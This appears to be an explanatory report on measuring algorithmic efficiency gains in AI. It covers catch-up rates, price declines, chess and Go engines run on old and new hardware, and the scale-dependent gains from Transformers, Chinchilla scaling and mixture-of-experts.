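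One comparison in the MIRI analysis is between two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks. Part of that improvement came from training the newer model to reason at length before it answers, which uses many more tokens per answer. The extra compute needed to run the model therefore offsets some of the saving in training compute.

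Critics objected that some of the lines start from inefficient models, especially Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people in the field believe that these models' developers used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker algorithms. A later model that matches Grok 3 with a tenth of the compute may simply be using methods that other leading developers already had. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3, and it reached the same score level with far less estimated compute, a difference too large to come from one week of improvement in the best algorithms.

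A rerun without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 gave an average of 44 and left the median at 16, so these two models don't explain most of the result. But the objection still affects what the result means, because the analysis has to leave out the many leading models that have no reliable public estimate of their training compute. Each line therefore starts from the first model with a usable estimate, which may be much less efficient than the best models of its time. OpenAI's o1, for example, would have reached Grok 3's level first, plausibly with less compute. Catching up with the most efficient leader would be better evidence of how fast the best methods are improving than catching up with Grok 3.

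Errors in the compute estimates also matter. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Overestimating the compute used by the first model to reach a level makes followers seem to catch up faster than they did, while overestimating a follower's compute makes it seem to catch up more slowly.

Catch-up can also be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on text written by the leading model and know that the level is within reach. Later developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmarks, or trained them on text that contains the test questions. But if the new method's curve is steeper, the leader gains more than its followers save. Policymakers can use a catch-up rate of 16 or 60 to estimate how soon smaller developers may be able to copy a dangerous capability, but the rate does not measure how fast the leader's effective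 compute is growing.

### Why prices say less about training

Prices are easier to observe than training compute. In *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The report covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that the estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each score over time. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question.

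The measured cost of reaching a given score is the cost of running a finished model. A developer can lower it by training a smaller model on more text, even if this takes more training compute. The price of an answer also depends on the chips, how well the provider uses them, how many tokens the model writes and how much profit the provider wants to make. If a competitor forces a provider to halve its prices, the measured cost falls by half even though no training method has improved.

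*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove some of these effects. It finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To reduce the effect of competition, the study looked only at open models, which many companies can offer. It then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about a factor of 3 a year. This is closer to a measure of better software, but it still measures the efficiency of running models rather than training them.

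*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this result with Epoch AI's halving time of eight months for training compute and a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. As halving times, the three are about seven and a half, eight and six months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first figure concerns the cost of running models and the second the compute for training them, and either could change without the other.

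### Ways to narrow the gap

The most direct remedy is to train models with old methods at larger scales. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, so that developers' choices can't distort the comparison. Such experiments could show whether a gain grows or shrinks over the range they cover. Any estimate beyond the largest run with the old method would still be an extrapolation.

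Researchers would also have to decide what counts as the old method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data instead of new algorithms. An old network design trained on today's data would benefit from the better data, so the experiment would measure only the gain from the design. Training it on old data would let the experiment measure both gains, but there might not be enough old text for a run of frontier size.

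A cheaper approach is to compare each method only with its immediate predecessor and multiply the gains. If a new method is twice as efficient as the last one, training the last one to the frontier level takes only twice the frontier budget, instead of hundreds or thousands of times as much. Only the developers could make such comparisons for their latest unpublished methods. The product of the gains equals the total gain if every comparison uses the same level of performance, or if the gains are the same at every scale. Otherwise, the product can differ greatly from the total gain.

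For example, suppose that the old method from the worked cases, with an exponent of 0.10, improves in two steps, first to 0.11 and then to 0.12. Researchers measure a gain of 2.3 times from the first step, when the largest run uses 10^24 FLOP, and 3.2 times from the second, when the largest run uses 10^26 FLOP. Multiplying the two gives 7.3. But the original method would need 16 times as much compute to match the newest method at 10^26 FLOP. The product is too low because the first gain was measured only at the smaller scale, and it is larger at 10^26 FLOP. Measurement errors also multiply. If ten successive estimates are each 20% too high, their product is about six times too high.

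Researchers can also wait for models trained with less compute to match the frontier level. If catch-up progress is 16-fold a year, a follower should match today's best model with a tenth of the compute in about ten months. At threefold a year, it would take about two years. Researchers could then measure how much less compute that level requires, though some of the saving may come from help the follower got from the leader's model. During a two-year wait, the frontier would rise by about twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 if it kept to the rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and the efficiency gain at the new frontier would again be unknown.

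For some forecasts, it may be better not to convert progress into compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also compares models from different dates trained with about the same amount of compute. Their capability rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. This comparison needs no new runs with the old method, and it can include the largest models. But the two groups with the most compute, at around 4 × 10^26 FLOP, contained only three models each. Expressing the improvement as a compute gain would again require a value for k. A forecaster who kept it in capability units would have to explain what an extra 0.4 units allows a model to do.

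## What do chess and Go programs show about better software and peak strength?

Many old chess and Go programs still run, so researchers can pair software and hardware from different years, a comparison they can't make with language models. They can run a 2013 program on a 2021 computer, or slow a modern program to the speed of a 1994 PC. If the old program loses to the new one, they can give it more time per move until it stops losing.

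### How computing time becomes playing strength

Elo ratings estimate players' strength from the results of their games. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Only differences matter, because adding the same number to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged. The formula has the same S-shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an opponent in place of a benchmark.

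A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is winning. The computation needed grows quickly as the program looks further ahead. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the example of a game with ten possible moves per turn, where looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions and looking six turns ahead means evaluating a million.

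In the 1970s, Ken Thompson tested how speed affects strength by playing versions of his chess program Belle against each other. Each extra level of search added about 200 Elo points at ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that, according to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013). A level required roughly six times the speed, so each doubling of speed added about 77 points. Returns also diminish in modern programs. Hippke, who has tested several, estimates in a discussion of Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) that doubling compute adds about 300 points when a program has very little, about 70 at the speeds where programs usually run, and about 30 at the high end.

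Because of these diminishing returns, if a new program keeps the same Elo lead over its rival as both get more time, its compute gain is growing. When doubling compute adds 70 points, the rival needs twice the compute to make up a 70-point lead. When doubling adds only 30 points, the rival needs five times the compute.

### Decades of ratings

Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over the four decades before 2013. Go programs gained about one stone, the usual unit of handicap, a year over three decades. Grace collected these records and compared them with how much a given program improves on faster computers. The estimates are very noisy, but they are consistent with hardware and software contributing roughly equally to the gains. On equivalent hardware, Rybka 1.1, the best chess program of 2006, was rated 204 Elo points below its successor Rybka 4.1, so better software had raised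 the strength available from the same machine.

Thompson, Ge and Manso collected ratings and computing power for programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a straight line to Elo against the logarithm of computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go.

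That 88% includes any software gains that arrived alongside faster computers, because computing power was the fit's only input and software improved over the same decades. It therefore doesn't measure the share of progress that faster computers caused. Levy and Newborn's older analysis had a similar problem. It attributed the whole rise in chess ratings between 1978 and 1989 to deeper search, made possible by faster hardware, which, as Grace points out, leaves roughly none of the rise to better software. Thompson and colleagues also measured computing power in chess by the positions a program examines per second, so more efficient code counts as more computing power. They argue that engineers' own experiments, and the money people spent on bigger machines, prove that computing power improves performance. That is surely right, but this evidence doesn't show how much of the progress came from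 hardware and how much from software.

The slope itself is plausible. A gain of 242 points for ten times the computing power is about 73 points per doubling, close to the figures for Belle and for modern programs at ordinary speeds. This rate is probably too high for the best programs on fast computers, where each doubling adds less.

Neither study provides much evidence on whether software gains grow or shrink with compute, because both rely mainly on programs running on the computers of their own day. Answering that question requires testing programs on hardware from other periods.

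### Old programs on new computers

Christiano proposed two experiments and offered a prize for running them. The first runs the old program on the hardware of its time and measures how little compute the new program needs to beat it. The second runs the new program on modern hardware and measures how much compute the old program needs to compete. They correspond, respectively, to the gain at fixed performance and the gain at fixed budget. Christiano imagines a new program that needs only 1% of the old hardware's compute, while the old program needs 10,000 times the modern hardware's compute. The gain would be 100-fold at the old level of performance and 10,000-fold at the new one.

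Christiano expected the second gain to be larger because programmers design for the computers they have. Part of the apparent improvement in software comes from making good use of a big computer, and that part helps little on a small one.

Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) had already covered much of the first experiment. Hippke played about 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, a version of one of the strongest chess programs, slower versions of itself and some older programs. He then matched search speeds to the processors of past years. Stockfish 8 needed 68 million instructions per second to play at a rating of 2,850, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. An ordinary 486 processor from 1994 could run 70 million. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997, had 480 chips built specially for chess.

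Hippke estimates that the gain over the programs of the time was between 100- and 1,000-fold at its largest. It was smaller on the even slower machines of the 386 era, where he suggests no program can do very much. Over that range, the software gain grew with compute. The experiment doesn't show whether the gain kept growing at the highest levels of compute, because it compared Stockfish with old programs only on old hardware.

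For the second experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play equally well. Over the same period, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. The old program on a 2021 processor would therefore still be weaker than the new program on a 2013 processor, and would need about four times more compute to catch up.

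The eightfold increase in speed closed 189 points of the gap between the two versions. That is half of the 379-point gap on an independent rating list, or 30% of the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers found by playing versions against each other. Hippke concludes that software accounts for the remaining 50% to 70% of the progress. These figures don't fit perfectly with the 32-fold figure. The first three doublings in speed closed 189 points, so even on the independent list the last two doublings needed to reach 32-fold would have to close 190, although later doublings usually add less. The 32-fold figure is more trustworthy than the percentages because it comes from direct matches and needs no rating scale. But all the games were played at 30 seconds or less, so Hippke could only assume that the result holds for longer ones.

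Programs further apart in age are harder to compare. Hippke also ran Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games, which gives almost no information about the size of the gap. Hippke also notes that almost all chess programs before about 1996 used multiple processor cores poorly or could use only one, so more hardware may help them less than its speed suggests.

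With unlimited time, an old chess program should match any new one, because a program that could search every line to the end of the game would play perfectly. Old and new programs share a ceiling, like two language models with the same irreducible loss. But no computer can search chess that far, so the practical question is how much compute the old program needs to match the new one at achievable levels of play.

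In Go, that amount may already be out of reach. One commenter on Christiano's post writes that KataGo, a modern Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with one step of search per move, and that old programs can't reach that level even on large clusters. The comment doesn't describe a test of this claim, and it leaves out the compute used to train KataGo, which the older programs never had.

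### Learned evaluation

Chess and Go programs both reached higher peak strength after programmers replaced hand-written evaluation with neural networks. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, started with random play and learned only from games against itself. For each position, its network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. A search uses these estimates to find better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then trains to predict the moves the search selected and the result of the game, which makes the next search stronger. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* puts AlphaZero's chess rating that year at just below 3,500.

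Leela Chess Zero is a public program of the same type. Hippke found in 2020 experiments that it reached about 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 reached that level with half the compute. The comparison shifted in Leela's favour as compute increased, and Hippke describes Leela as scaling slightly better than traditional programs at high compute and worse at low compute. This matches the steeper curve in the worked cases, and neural networks went on to outperform traditional programs on modern machines.

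Stockfish later adopted a small network of its own, NNUE, which runs efficiently on ordinary processors because it recalculates only the parts that a move affects. According to Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, the new version examined half as many positions per second. It played better anyway, because it judged each position more accurately. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the results of two matches against the old evaluation, both from 2020:

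| Thinking time per game | Processor threads | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | 1 | 24,193 | 27,264 | 8,543 | 93 |
| 20 seconds, plus 0.2 per move | 8 | 12,756 | 24,567 | 2,677 | 89 |

In the second match, both sides had twice the time and eight times as many threads, nominally 16 times the compute, and the lead fell by only about three points. If each doubling of compute adds fewer points at the higher setting, as other tests suggest, the network's compute gain held steady or grew.

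The neural network evaluation's advantage grew as developers trained better networks. According to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in the Lichess post *SF wiki exploration*, the old evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker by the time developers removed it in August 2023. Making up 250 points would take about 12 times the compute if each doubling of compute adds 70 points, and over 300 times if it adds 30. The result depends on how many points a doubling is assumed to add, and a similar assumption affected the results when researchers converted language models' capability scores into compute.

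Later versions of Stockfish saved compute and raised peak strength. Stockfish's announcement of version 17 says that users can analyse games at least six times faster than with version 14 at roughly the same quality. Version 17 also gained up to 46 Elo points over version 16. Version 18 gained up to 46 more, and version 19 up to another 44.

Learned evaluation makes swapping old and new hardware a less fair comparison. Stockfish's network learned from the evaluations of millions of positions, which took computing power that nobody had in the 1990s, and the program would still benefit from that training on an old PC. Christiano wanted to exclude such knowledge, or at least measure its effect, because counting it could greatly overstate what human research alone had contributed.

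### KataGo's saving and its later peak

Training compute is easier to see in Go. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, trained on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo passed ELF's strength after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years, about one-fiftieth as much compute. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF when both used equal amounts of search.

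Much of the saving came from getting more information out of each game. A network needs many games to learn who is winning, because each game gives only one result, but it needs long searches to learn which moves to play. AlphaZero compromised by searching for equally long on every move. KataGo ran a long search on about a quarter of its moves and a quick one on the rest, so it finished more games with the same compute. It also learned to predict which player would own each point of the board at the end. This extra target shows which regions the network misjudged, which the game's result alone does not. Another change gave the network information about the whole board at stages where it would otherwise have used only nearby points.

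Wu tested six techniques by removing one at a time in runs of about two days. Without a given technique, training took between 1.25 and 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Multiplying the six factors gives a 9.1-fold gain, far below 50. This calculation assumes the techniques work independently. Differences in engineering probably explain part of the gap, but three of the techniques, including the whole-board information, had little effect early in training and more later. Wu suspects their value was still growing when the runs stopped, which would make 9.1 an underestimate.

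KataGo's 2019 run was mainly catching up with existing programs. It beat ELF, but the volunteer project Leela Zero had already trained larger networks that were stronger than both. The next run, from December 2019 to June 2020, set a record among public programs. According to KataGo's project page, it passed the 2019 run in 12 to 14 days and ended well ahead of Leela Zero's strongest networks. Its best network was rated 1,919, against 908 for the final network of 2019 on the same scale.

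The 2020 run used roughly 6,700 GPU-days, about 13 times as many as the 2019 run but only a quarter of ELF's total. KataGo's developers estimate that their newer methods were 1.5 to 2 times as efficient as those of 2019. Most of the thousand-point rise therefore came from longer training and larger networks, which the earlier 50-fold saving had made practical. The ratings somewhat overstate the larger networks' advantage, because both sides had equal amounts of search in each game and a larger network takes longer per step. However, a network the same size as the final 2019 one reached 1,645, so size accounts for less than half of the rise.

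KataGo has continued to improve. Volunteers have contributed computing time to a new run since November 2020, and by late 2026 it had produced over 106 million training games, compared with 4.2 million in the 2019 run. In August 2026, the developers began switching the run to transformers, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier models. The run's top-rated network is now a transformer.

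Comparisons with AlphaZero are less certain because DeepMind never released it. Still, KataGo is good evidence that more efficient training can raise peak strength, because its methods kept working in longer runs and its developers used the compute they saved to train further.

### Hex and the ceiling of perfect play

Hex is simple enough for programs to reach perfect play on small boards. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He compared the best of them with MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

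On every board, strength stayed low until training compute reached a threshold, then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute until it levelled off at perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

Jones varied compute and kept the training method the same, so the study doesn't measure software progress, but its results help show what a more efficient method would achieve. On a 9×9 board, one GPU reached perfect play in under three hours. A training method that was seven times more efficient would cut this to less than half an hour, but it couldn't improve on perfect play. If the trend continued to 10×10, the same method would reach perfect play there with the compute previously needed for 9×9. The efficiency gain would therefore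 raise the highest capability only if someone used it to train on a larger board.

Jones also measured how far search can replace training. A network with ten times more training compute could reach the same strength with about 15 times less search per move, down to a minimum of a single step, and more search could likewise make up for less training. A developer who saves compute on training can therefore get a stronger player by putting the savings into either more training or more search. A comparison at equal search, like KataGo's ratings, accounts for only one of these two uses of compute.

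*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes earlier work that found similar scaling in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

### How far the analogy goes

Elo ratings become less informative near the top of chess because strong programs draw so often. In the two NNUE matches, the share of draws rose from 45% to 61% when both sides had more compute. The new version's Elo lead fell slightly, even though its wins per loss rose from 2.8 to 4.8.

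Stockfish's developers also count game pairs, in which the programs play the same opening twice and swap colours. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo points on version 15 while winning up to 12 times more pairs than it lost. A 50-point lead means an expected score of only 57%. Both figures can be true if about two-thirds of the pairs are tied. When doubling compute adds only 30 points at the top, this may be partly because few games between top programs are decisive. This is another reason to prefer direct tests, such as the 32-fold result for Stockfish 3, to conversions from Elo.

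A bigger difference from language models is the supply of data. Go and chess programs can generate as many games as their computers allow, and the rules determine who won. Language-model developers have a limited supply of text, and no rule determines whether an essay is good. Mathematics problems are closer to Go when a computer can check the answers. Methods don't always transfer even between board games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) took several ideas from KataGo but warns that their usefulness depends on the game, because finishing more long Go games may call for a different use of compute than supplying more deeply searched chess positions.

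One commenter objected that Christiano's choice of chess was biased, since people can measure chess progress over many decades only because it was slow and steady, with no single breakthrough that solved the problem. Christiano replied that machine learning also advances through many small tricks, and that learning about several fields is better than learning about none. Both points seem fair. Chess can show that old software sometimes catches up with newer software when given a modest multiple of the compute, but the 32-fold figure shouldn't be applied to language models.

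A single rating can also hide weaknesses. Elo assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C, and as Jones notes, this fails completely in a game like rock-paper-scissors. KataGo's developers use a variety of networks in their rating games to reduce the problem, but nearly all of these are versions of KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested KataGo against programs trained specifically to exploit its mistakes, and they beat it. Such a program only needs to find positions that KataGo misjudges, and it needn't play well against anyone else. KataGo's latest networks had by then trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as long as the run that first passed ELF.

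## Which language-model innovations gained more as training grew?

Researchers have rebuilt and retrained old language-model designs, but so far mostly on small budgets. The fullest attempt is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the years up to 2023. They first measured individual innovations, then trained old and new designs at several scales. Most of the innovations saved little compute, but replacing the LSTM with the Transformer saved more, and that gain grew with scale.

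### LSTMs and Transformers

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. It learns what to add to that memory, what to keep and what to erase. It can use information from earlier in the text only if that information is still in the memory.

The Transformer, introduced in 2017, uses a mechanism called attention, which lets each token draw directly on every earlier token. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. In training, a Transformer processes all the tokens of a passage at once, while an LSTM must finish one before starting the next. This saves a lot of time on modern chips, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it can't explain an efficiency gain measured in FLOP.

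### Removing one component at a time

Transformers in 2023 differed from the first ones in many details. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss every version could reach.

The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range. Newer designs normalize before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. Replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW, a more elaborate rule for adjusting the parameters, gave a 1.67-fold gain. Rotary encoding, a newer way to encode the order of the tokens, gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each layer, gave 1.17-fold. Different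 schedules for changing the size of the parameter adjustments during training made less than 5% difference. The papers that first proposed such components generally reported much larger gains than later comparisons did.

Multiplying these factors overstates their joint effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" that combined the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule. Multiplying the gains from testing each change separately predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient. The measured gain was 1.33-fold when estimated from lines fitted to many runs, and 2.7-fold when estimated by comparing individual training curves. With the switch from the LSTM included, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

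Their explanation is that the parts of each design suit one another. A Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than in a Model T, and an old component may likewise do worse in a new network than in its original one. Removing components one at a time would then exaggerate the value of each. In KataGo's removal tests, however, multiplying the components' individual savings gave a figure far below the total saving, so such products can be too low as well as too high.

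### The same comparison at several scales

The small experiments left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes on the same collection of web text. They fitted a separate learning rate for each design and size, which sets how much each training step adjusts the parameters. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

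A Transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15 FLOP, while the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At the top of the tested range, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. The difference between the two exponents, 0.093 and 0.067, reflects this widening gap.

The Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, and changing the optimizer also made little difference. The changes made after 2017 therefore look roughly scale-invariant. But if the 0.004 difference between the exponents is real, extrapolating from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP nearly doubles the gain from those changes.

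To estimate the gains at the frontier, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines along a trend in the compute of notable models. The trend grows 4.2-fold a year and reaches 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2025, so its value for 2023 is about 10^22 FLOP. At that level, they estimate that an early Transformer had a 352-fold advantage over an LSTM. GPT-4, the biggest run of 2023, used over 10^25 FLOP, and the same lines would give a much larger advantage at that scale.

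### Splitting compute between model size and data

The second scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens only as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate, a result called Chinchilla scaling after a model they trained. Later work traced the earlier error to the small size of Kaplan's experiments, among other causes.

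Gundlach and colleagues calculate the effect of the mistake by assuming that Hoffmann's formula for loss is correct and applying it to Kaplan's recommendations. The error from limited model size then shrinks as C^(−0.25), but the error from limited data shrinks only as C^(−0.076). Because these exponents differ, the sum of the two errors doesn't follow a power law. Most of the excess loss comes from limited model size at low compute, but nearly all of it comes from limited data at high compute. The table applies their formulas at five compute budgets.

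| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters under Kaplan's rule | Tokens under Kaplan's rule | Share of excess loss due to limited data | Compute gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.7 million | 960 million | 29% | 2.6 |
| 10^19 | 270 million | 6.2 billion | 57% | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 75% | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 41 billion | 40 billion | 82% | 3.4 |
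| 10^23 | 220 billion | 75 billion | 87% | 7.3 |

At 10^16 FLOP, Kaplan's rule makes the model too small. Near 10^19 FLOP, it gives about 23 tokens per parameter, almost the same as the later rule's 20, so switching to the later rule gains almost nothing. At 10^23 FLOP, it gives one token for every three parameters, which is too little data for the model's size. As compute grows, the gain from switching therefore falls to a minimum, then rises ever more steeply, approaching a power law with an exponent of about 0.51 only at very high compute.

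A team testing the two rules at 10^19 FLOP would have found no reason to switch. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took until 2022 partly because the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs. The figures in the table assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, so those who departed from it may have lost less.

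### What the gains add up to

By 2023, the combined gain over the LSTM was 3,360-fold. This is the product of a 352-fold gain from the early Transformer, about 3.6 from Chinchilla scaling, 1.33 from later changes to the Transformer, and an assumed factor of two from mixture-of-experts (covered below). Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues calculate shares on a logarithmic scale, on which the two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the total.

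The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimated a total gain of 6,930-fold for 2023, 89% of it scale-dependent, and 21,400-fold for 2025, 91% of it scale-dependent. The conference abstract still gives 6,930. The revised version reaches the same conclusion about scale, but its total for 2023 is half as large, which makes it six to seven times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Better data, better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and many small innovations could explain that gap, but so could errors in either estimate.

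These totals are gains at fixed budget, and the gains at fixed performance are much smaller. On the fitted lines, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute to match an early Transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP and a good split between model size and data. But the Transformer would need only about 220 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP. Using the 1,300 figure for the compute saved in reproducing old results would therefore overstate the saving about sixfold.

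Forethought uses the first version's figures to show how much of the gain depended on growing compute. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain between 2017 and 2025 shrinks from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and the doubling time for efficiency lengthens from about 7 months to 13. Most of the remaining gain comes from a single change, the switch to the Transformer.

### Progress relative to what?

When gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. Measured against LSTMs, efficiency still improves by about 63% a year. The Transformers' compute grows 4.2-fold a year, while the compute an LSTM would need to match them grows almost sevenfold. The measured gain is the ratio of these two growth rates.

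The same models show no growth compared with dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, because the study treats the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of two. Compared with Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule, the growth rate changes with scale. It is close to zero around 10^19 FLOP and averages about 60% a year between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, according to the formula behind the table.

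*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the progress behind the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated to innovations whose gains grew as training grew.

A commenter objected that Ho and colleagues had data on models of many sizes and dates after 2018, so their fit should in principle have found no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. The objection is fair, but compute and publication date rose together in the data, so the fit can't separate their effects well.

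The pattern may also reflect what developers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers worked on methods suited to large runs because their own runs were growing. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might instead find methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. The history of the Transformer can't rule this out, because compute grew throughout.

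### Sorting innovations by scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to sort innovations into two groups. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but helps little or even hurts at low compute. They used published results to assign innovations to these groups, then tested five methods on nanoGPT, a small public version of GPT-2.

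They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They calculated each gain by dividing 50,000 by the number of steps the modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final loss. If the modified model never matched it, they compared the number of steps each model took to reach the modified model's best loss. A gain below 1 means the method wasted compute.

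| Method | Group | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three together | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

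Multi-query attention shares part of the attention calculation to make the finished model faster to run, and sparse attention limits each token to drawing on some of the earlier ones. Both did badly in the small model and had little net effect in the larger one. FlashAttention does the usual attention calculation with fewer transfers to and from the chip's slower memory. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of operations.

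The results only weakly support the division into two groups. The supposedly independent gains shrank as the model grew, and the joint gain fell by almost half. The dependent methods improved with size, but neither had a measured gain above 1. Those two figures also conflict with the study's own definition, under which both gains should be at least 1, because in the larger model both methods ended with a lower loss (3.535 and 3.418) than the unmodified model (3.542).

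Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially when one is only about twice the other. Sanderson and colleagues also stopped training after 50,000 steps because of cost, although the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge. A method that only speeds up early training would look better in such short runs than in full ones. Unlike in Gundlach's removal tests, the three independent gains nearly multiplied, with products of 3.65 and 1.92.

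Published translation results provide a useful check on the estimated gain from the Transformer. In 2017 the best earlier English-to-French model had used 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and a Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18. From this and a similar comparison, Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 20- to 50-fold. According to Forethought, Gundlach's lines give about 91-fold at the compute of the first Transformers. The two estimates use different tasks and compare the Transformer with different models, so a two- to fivefold difference is not surprising. The translation results confirm that the Transformer's advantage was already large at scales well above those of Gundlach's experiments.

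Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* summarizes the research as showing that the improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate. The estimates from published work fit that summary better than the nanoGPT runs do, because the runs didn't include the Transformer or mixture-of-experts, the two largest gains on the list.

### Mixture-of-experts

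A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the network's layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. For example, DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter model used 2.8 billion per token.

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test mixture-of-experts models, because routing is hard to get right in very small models. They assumed a gain of at most twofold at every scale, based on several earlier comparisons. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger gain. They trained over 300 models at Ant Group, with up to 28 billion parameters, and measured how much compute a dense model needed to match the loss of a mixture-of-experts model. The gain grew as the model used a smaller share of its experts per token, and it also grew with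 compute, following a power law.

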